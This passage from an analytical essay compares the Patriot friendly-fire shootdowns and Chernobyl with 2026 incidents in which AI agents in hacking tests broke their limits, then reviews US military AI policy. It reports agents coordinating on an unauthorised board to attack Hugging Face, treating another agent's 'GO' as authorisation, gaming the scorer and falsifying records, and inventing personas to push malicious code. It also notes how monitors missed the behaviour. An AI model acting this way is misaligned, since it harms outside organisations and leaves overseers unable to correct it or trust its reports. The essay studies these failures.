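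An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The standby arrangement was only days old, and the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

### Two mistakes in two million chances

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries. If each battery had tracked each flight once, the system would have had nearly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and its two shootdowns of friendly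 aircraft would amount to less than one mistake per million chances.

The record looks much worse when measured by launches. Hawley counts 11 engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft.

Both measures are fair, and the gap between them explains why such a fault is hard to find in testing. A test with 10,000 friendly tracks would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of producing even one mistake if mistakes came at random. But they don't come at random. Hawley reports that Patriot crews run into this kind of trouble particularly when a test departs from its script and presents them with something they haven't seen before. A few tests of that kind can therefore reveal more than a very large number of routine ones.

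The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### What the Army knew about Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

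In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which Hawley attributes to errors in classifying and identifying tracks. Nobody was hurt, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot. In 1992 Hawley told the people who developed the system and its training that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. He also made the argument in a paper that went unpublished at the time. Neither warning had any effect.

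Some of the same kinds of incident recurred in later operational tests. Hawley doesn't name those tests or give numbers, so we can't tell how often a test had shown the exact error that killed the Tornado's crew. The evidence on IFF, the encrypted identity check, is firmer. The Defense Science Board writes that it had performed poorly in many training exercises and that its failure in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise".

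The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Patriot Performance in Iraq* applies that remark to the general problem behind the friendly-fire incidents, but in the board's report it refers only to IFF. The difference matters because a working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, according to the British inquiry, while the F/A-18 shootdown began with the false detection of a ballistic missile.

The board was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Its full report is classified and may explain this more fully. Hawley offers several reasons for the Army's broader neglect. The Army became complacent after its success in 1991. It then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, apparently assuming that an automated system needed less skill. The Pentagon also does most of its serious testing when a system is almost finished and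 there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

His list does not include secrecy, since he had warned the responsible people directly and they were free to act. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team read the 1992 paper and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

Hawley's account calls for some caution because it is a story in which he turns out to be right. He also admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation far better than how many they will make or when. An Army official in 1992 would therefore have had to weigh a warning with no date or probability against the system's apparent recent success in battle.

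Immediately after the accidents, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this largely removed Patriot from the war, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that tests of software upgrades were still producing incidents like those of 2003.

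### A shutdown system that could raise power

The main source on the reactor is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. In it, safety advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, revised their 1986 verdict. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that blamed the designers much more heavily than earlier Soviet accounts had.

A reactor's control rods slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most RBMK rods also had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod came back down and the graphite pushed that water out, the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up before the absorber got there.

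One rod made little difference, but an emergency shutdown inserted nearly all of them. The effect depended on how much absorbing capacity was already in the core, a margin that operators expressed as a number of rods. With a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown strongly reduced the reaction from the start. Research after the accident found that with a margin of seven, the rods increased the reaction for the first eight of the 18 seconds they took to go in fully.

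Steam also made the reactor dangerous. The cooling water absorbed neutrons, so boiling more of it could speed up the reaction, which then boiled more water. The design documents had described steam's effect on the reaction as negative in normal running, but it was strongly positive in a reactor with well-used fuel.

### Who knew about the rods

Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, which exploded two and a half years later. According to a letter published in translation by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, the effect at Ignalina peaked at 0.03β when the 24 emergency rods moved together. One β is roughly the amount of excess reactivity at which a reactor's power runs away almost instantly. If the translation is right, the measured effect was about 3 per cent of that, which may help explain why it didn't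 cause more alarm.

According to the Soviet commission's report in INSAG-7, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, called the effect extremely dangerous and predicted that a more thorough analysis would reveal other hazardous situations. The proposals at the time were to redesign the rods, analyse how the reactor would behave in accidents, and, until that work was finished, limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely.

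The design institute told every plant with an RBMK that it would limit how many control rods could be fully withdrawn, but it never did. Its draft rule would have given little protection anyway, because it allowed up to 150 of the 211 rods to be fully withdrawn. That could have left a margin of only three to five rods, when the operating rules already required 15. In December 1984 a Soviet council approved a plan to bring older RBMKs closer to the safety standards, but its experts overlooked several of the characteristics that mattered in the 1986 Chernobyl accident. INSAG-7 reports a widespread view that the conditions that would make the rod effect important would never occur.

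The fault was fixable. Within six weeks of the explosion, the Soviet authorities had announced changes, including keeping the rods partly inserted, and they later replaced the rods with a better design.

News of the rod effect reached the plants, but nobody followed it up or added it to the operating instructions. The operators thought the 15-rod minimum was meant to help them keep power even across the core, and didn't know that it also kept the shutdown system safe. This looks more like neglect than concealment.

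The silence about a 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant looks deliberate. An official commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame, but the declared cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The operators of other RBMK reactors never learned the real causes.

Soviet officials also left the rods out of their August 1986 account to the IAEA and blamed the operators almost entirely. Western analysts were apparently the first to propose the rod effect publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The chairman of the later inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that an official who approved the investigation had warned him it could have serious political consequences.

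### The night of 26 April 1986

The fatal test at Chernobyl was meant to show whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a loss of electricity. The Soviet commission's view was that engineers should have settled this before Unit 4 went into service in 1983. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts, but power dropped almost to zero during preparations, and the operators could raise it only to 200, by withdrawing more control rods. A calculation after the accident put the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight rods. The operators probably didn't know this figure, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

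The test began at 01:23:04, and for half a minute nothing seemed wrong. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for excessive power came on three seconds later. Nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, a signal indicated rising pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel. The control rods jammed partway down.

Investigators still disagree about what started the power surge at Chernobyl. The Soviet commission thought pressing the emergency shutdown button did, though it couldn't establish why the operator had pressed it. Another view, set out in Nuclear Engineering International, is that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling at the bottom of the core, and the steam drove up the power. D'Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident*, simulated the control rods with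 a three-dimensional French program. The results matched the first seconds of the simulation in INSAG-7 but couldn't explain the high-power signals the instruments recorded.

The operators' share of the blame is disputed too. The IAEA's advisers withdrew several accusations from 1986 because some of the supposed violations hadn't broken any rule. They still thought the crew had shown poor judgment, especially in changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, blamed the design. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that if a reactor explodes under conditions its operators can't avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its operation.

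Most of this doesn't undermine the case that a warning was neglected. If boiling started the surge, the 1983 measurements didn't identify the trigger, but engineers had known about the steam effect for longer than they had known about the rods. INSAG-7 similarly argues that what matters is that the rod fault existed and could have caused the accident.

### From early warning to accident

Both accidents followed roughly the same course, though one fit it more closely than the other. The people responsible treated a sign of trouble as rare or manageable, and use of the system continued or grew. Then an unusual situation arose that left no time to correct the error.

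The early sign was much clearer for the reactor, because engineers had a repeatable measurement from the same machine that later exploded. The warnings about Patriot came from research on automation, loosely reported close calls, tests that Hawley doesn't identify, and an IFF fault that everyone seems to have known about.

The RBMK's designers also made something close to an explicit judgement that the dangerous conditions wouldn't arise. No such judgement about Patriot is on record. The Army appears to have inferred from Patriot's success in 1991 that the system was reliable, which is a different mistake from examining a known fault and accepting it.

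Patriot changed mainly in how widely it was used. A mode that the Army had told crews to avoid became normal practice, and by 2003 it was operating amid tens of thousands of friendly flights. The RBMK changed less visibly. As its fuel aged, engineers removed the extra absorbers that a fresh core needed, which strengthened the steam effect. Unit 4 was therefore more dangerous in 1986 than when engineers had measured its rods in 1983, although nobody had altered the design. A swarm whose software changes every week could diverge from its test results much faster.

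The unusual situations had little in common. The Tornado's crew faced a broken transponder, a late shipment and an overly broad setting, none of them very strange in a war. At Chernobyl, the operators themselves put the reactor into its dangerous state over about an hour, without understanding what they were doing.

The Patriot crew had a minute and would have done better to use all of it, while the reactor's operators had only seconds, and their one quick remedy probably made things worse.

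In two of these three disasters, a safety measure contributed to the accident. Putting the launchers on standby turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the shutdown button increased power. If the captain's last resort is a recall order, her engineers need to test it with the swarm jammed, low on battery and out of position, as well as on a calm day over a training range, because she is likely to need it in those harder conditions.

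Secrecy also mattered more at Chernobyl than in the Patriot case. With greater openness, the operators at Chernobyl could have refused to run the reactor with so few rods in the core. Openness would have helped less with Patriot, because the Army had heard Hawley's warning and carried on.

### Why two accidents prove only so much

These cases are well known because they ended badly. Suppose an armed force leaves 1,000 known faults unrepaired and five of them cause accidents. Investigators will find an ignored warning behind all five, but the other 995 faults will produce no report, so anyone who reads only the reports will conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster. Nobody has such a count for weapons or reactors, so the two accidents show that ignoring a warning can end in catastrophe, but not how often it does.

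Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Hawley's paper and the Ignalina letter stand out now because investigators knew what to search for. At the time, each was one document among many, and some of the others no doubt warned of things that never happened. Acting on every warning also has drawbacks, as the Air Force showed when it left Patriot barely able to defend anyone.

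These accidents are good evidence about how organisations treat bad news, but they can't show what a misaligned AI system would do when its operators tried to correct it. The reactor had no aims of its own, and neither did Patriot, which applied its criteria to a radar track. The people who set the warnings aside were dealing with stable faults that an engineer could measure again the next day.

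## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories had accidents of a kind that could not have happened with Patriot or the reactor. AI agents assigned to a test went on to attack outside organisations, in one case by the hundred. These are the closest known events to a swarm escaping its commander's control, although they involved no aircraft and nobody died.

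### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In one test, ExploitGym, each AI agent has to retrieve hidden text by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

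OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to reconstruct what had happened. Both organisations study risks from advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

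The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained some internal data.

The agents organised this themselves. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the board. A second agent, with the same task and a larger computing budget, took over much of the coordination. While active, it issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents persuaded others that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the group. The agents also developed conventions for telling one another to hold or stop, but they often duplicated work, and some ignored requests to pause.

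Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack spread, more than 90 per cent joined in. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

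Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it and searched Hugging Face for clues.

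OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, because a search for answers could have led the agents out of the test, and the imagined check explains why they kept going once they had the answers.

### Eight days before OpenAI noticed

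Warning signs had appeared from 12 May, when agents began leaving messages for one another during training. Later that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed the internal system they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board. The leaders who handled the crash had not understood that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. As at Chernobyl, staff had seen the problem but the people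 who restarted the system did not understand its significance, although the delay here was weeks rather than years.

The break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face discovered it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to activity on its own internal network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

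The attack had largely ended by then, though no one at OpenAI had decided to end it. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment in the early hours of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. For eight days, the people responsible could not correct the agents because they did not know what the agents were doing. But they always had a way to regain control, because they could end the runs as soon as they understood the problem. The incident therefore does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition.

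The outside researchers who investigated had only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and could not question the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important beyond the removals they marked. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

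They also found that about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All these cases were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more certain than the account of why the agents acted.

### The British tests and similar cases

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

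In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. The instructions named several systems as off limits but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. However, some agents exceeded their task even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly.

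By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That can't be treated as a general rate because the runs were not independent, and some agents were using what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also doesn't know when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

The behaviour started on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

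According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. In another set of AISI tests, every model sometimes broke the rules to complete its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways the wisher never intended.

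In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship model, had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. This time the exercise was entirely simulated, so the attacks could not affect anyone. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model exceeded its limits in a minority of cases even when the instructions stated them explicitly.

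Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test, which the company built after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket, a software security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the less flattering independent results. In some of the independent tests, Astra also created fake identities.

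Both results could be correct. OpenAI may have trained Astra to stop the behaviour that caused the July incident without changing how the model acts in other situations. That would be worrying for weapons, because a developer could fix each known failure and still not know what the model would do in a new situation.

### Repairs and newer cases

OpenAI locked away the research model behind the attack and paused part of its training of new models. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, and training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

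OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this claim with hindsight, after tuning its monitors to recognise the behaviour in this incident. People also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful too. According to Futurum Group, Astra's reasoning is shorter and harder to monitor than Sol's.

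AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access in a test. It is adding live monitoring and checking that agents can complete each task by the intended route. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

At least one similar incident has happened since. The research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian retelling of a BleepingComputer report, on 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test. In three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a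 test address it had set up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one.

Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to break in, but they had been ordered never to give up, so the incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions.

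Other recent attacks are harder to classify. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) says Google reported in November that criminals and suspected spies were using AI agents for whole stages of their attacks. Those agents were doing what their users wanted. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent targeted the AI company Perplexity and that related attacks obtained credentials from two other companies. We can't count this attack as a case of an agent exceeding its instructions without evidence of what those instructions were.

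### What carries over to weapons

The Hugging Face attack spread quickly partly because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. This resembles a fault shared by every copy, although some copies refused to join. Their refusals did not protect Hugging Face. Similarly, if nine of the captain's ten armed drones joined an improper attack, the tenth drone's refusal would not stop the other nine.

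OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Developers of a military swarm would also train its software to cooperate, and its members would have radio links from the start. The "GO" message is troubling because, in such a swarm, a drone waiting for the captain's permission might accept permission from another machine, especially if time was short. Deadlines also made one model far more aggressive in Payne's war games.

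Impossible tasks are also common in war. Suppose the launchers left the valley before the captain's drones arrived. The AI planner should report that there is nothing to attack. But if its developers had rewarded it for destroying launchers, it might instead search beyond the valley or accept a weaker match with the launcher profile. The July agents did something similar when they had no permitted way to succeed.

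Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but it took another company's investigation to find out whose agents were responsible. People would notice an explosion sooner than a data theft, but where several forces are flying drones, a commander might know about a strike for some time before realising that her own swarm had carried it out. She might also have less information than OpenAI's staff, who had access to the computers running their agents.

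The comparison has limits. These agents were taking hacking tests with their safeguards off, and they could not complete some of the tasks. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even in July, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of those running, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

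But a weapon's software may be more like the system in the test than like ChatGPT. A military wants a model that will attack when ordered, so it would have to remove or weaken any safeguard that makes the model refuse. It could add safeguards of its own, but nobody has published a test of how well those would work.

Weapons also have physical limits that software does not. The agents broke in more than two days after their first message on the new board, and small drones would have run out of power long before then. Ten drones with one warhead each can make at most ten strikes, whereas a program can be copied easily. However, an AI orchestrator on a command computer doesn't depend on the drones' batteries and could misuse the next group that soldiers launch. A strike on a village is also irreversible, whereas Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials.

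Much military software may be too narrow to fail in this way. A program that only keeps drones apart and divides up a search area cannot read a research paper, write programs or persuade other agents, as the July agents could. The comparison with those agents is therefore much stronger for an AI orchestrator or commander than for the drones themselves. In the drone experiments by Park and colleagues, the best commanders were large general-purpose models, the same kind that exceeded their instructions in 2026. An armed force could avoid much of the risk by not using such models as commanders, but it would lose some of the flexible, plain-language command that the Pentagon's contest is meant to provide.

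## How official documents weigh control risks against delay

The Pentagon set out how it would weigh speed against control six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its AI strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the department's senior leaders, includes a sentence that directly compares control risks with the risks of delay.

### "Imperfect alignment"

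In a memo section headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. If he means it as AI researchers do, he is accepting that some military AI won't do quite what its operators want. But officials also talk about aligning offices and policies, as Hegseth does later in the memo when he tells the Pentagon's AI office to make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. If he means it that way, he is accepting only that some offices and policies won't be fully coordinated.

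The technical reading seems more likely, because a defence secretary wouldn't need to weigh paperwork problems against losing a race. It isn't certain, though, so the sentence doesn't prove that the Pentagon has accepted weapons that don't follow commands.

The sentence also covers a wide range of software. The memo's projects include chatbots for three million staff and Agent Network, whose scope includes "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth is probably right about the chatbots, since a muddled summary may only waste someone's afternoon. But he sets no separate rule for weapons and doesn't estimate either of the two risks.

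He is much more precise about speed. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy. He says the department must eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification, as well as in contracting and hiring, and wants officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute and pass other obstacles up for an immediate decision.

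On a literal reading, that power could extend to the weapon reviews in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not a statute. But the memo doesn't mention the directive, and the Pentagon must already, by law, tell Congress when it waives the directive's requirements.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many of the barriers long overdue, but they criticize the department for not building up its ability to evaluate what it was now buying faster. In May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They report that the department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which suggests that safety reviews weren't the only thing slowing it down.

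### The Navy's version

In July, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence" for the Navy and Marine Corps. It repeats Hegseth's judgement that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy plans to run language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine expeditionary units, where they have to keep working when an enemy jams communications. If a ship lost its links, nobody elsewhere could correct its agents, so the crew would have to notice any mistakes themselves.

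The strategy's key metric is the time between capturing new data and producing a military response. By itself, this metric doesn't measure whether the response succeeds.

Cao also ordered the Navy to create an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. The council is to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Deciding on these changes in advance can be safer than improvising them. The improvised standby arrangement for the Patriot launchers was only days old when it contributed to Lieutenant White's death. But advance decisions would make the Navy safer only if its crews practised with the wartime rules in peacetime.

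The strategy would also "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). The people at that level know their equipment and what they need it for, but they may know little about how the same software behaves elsewhere.

### The president's memorandum

The White House's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not claim that speed outweighs alignment.

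The memorandum defines all four words. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A swarm that ignored the captain's recall would fail that standard.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks that NSPM-11 requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to adoption. Nguyen is right about the wording, but the memo's funding and penalty terms favour adoption. Research on controllability depends on "the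 availability of appropriations", whereas agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance, which means establishing that a system meets the standard. Their objection is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum requires the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. But it doesn't name anyone who must stop a system that fails the tests.

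NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a supplier that could remotely disable their weapons during a battle, but it also prevents the supplier from stepping in on its own when something goes wrong. OpenAI was able to end its agents' runs in July because it controlled the computers. A commander would have to rely on the military's own monitoring and recall.

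### An understaffed office

On 14 October 2026, the GAO reported that seven of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were vacant and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The working council for responsible AI hadn't met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance for generative AI, had taken priority. The GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

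These figures don't measure how well the Pentagon tests swarms. The division works on AI in general, weapons go through other reviews as well, and a count of efforts doesn't show which ones matter. The department had also finished 35 of the 64.

The division's position inside the Pentagon may be a more lasting problem. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for accelerating the adoption of AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains. In his memo, Hegseth reinforced that role by telling the office's chief to act as a "Wartime CDAO", to rank projects by "speed and impact", and to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. Even conscientious people in such an office can put speed ahead of caution, because their chief has to report on speed every month.

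### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether today's AI is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and about who should decide. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the most detailed account of both sides.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The restrictions were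 only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second option would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security.

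The two sides were closer on weapons than this suggests. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department rejected a company's right to forbid them. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports.

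Amodei refused, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and by early March Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The military still used Claude in the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that it helped to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so Anthropic's two limits did not prevent extensive targeting.

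Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after announcing the ban.

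On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind it doesn't require malicious intent, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. The California order describes the refusals more mildly, saying that they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked to fix them. Amodei had also said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

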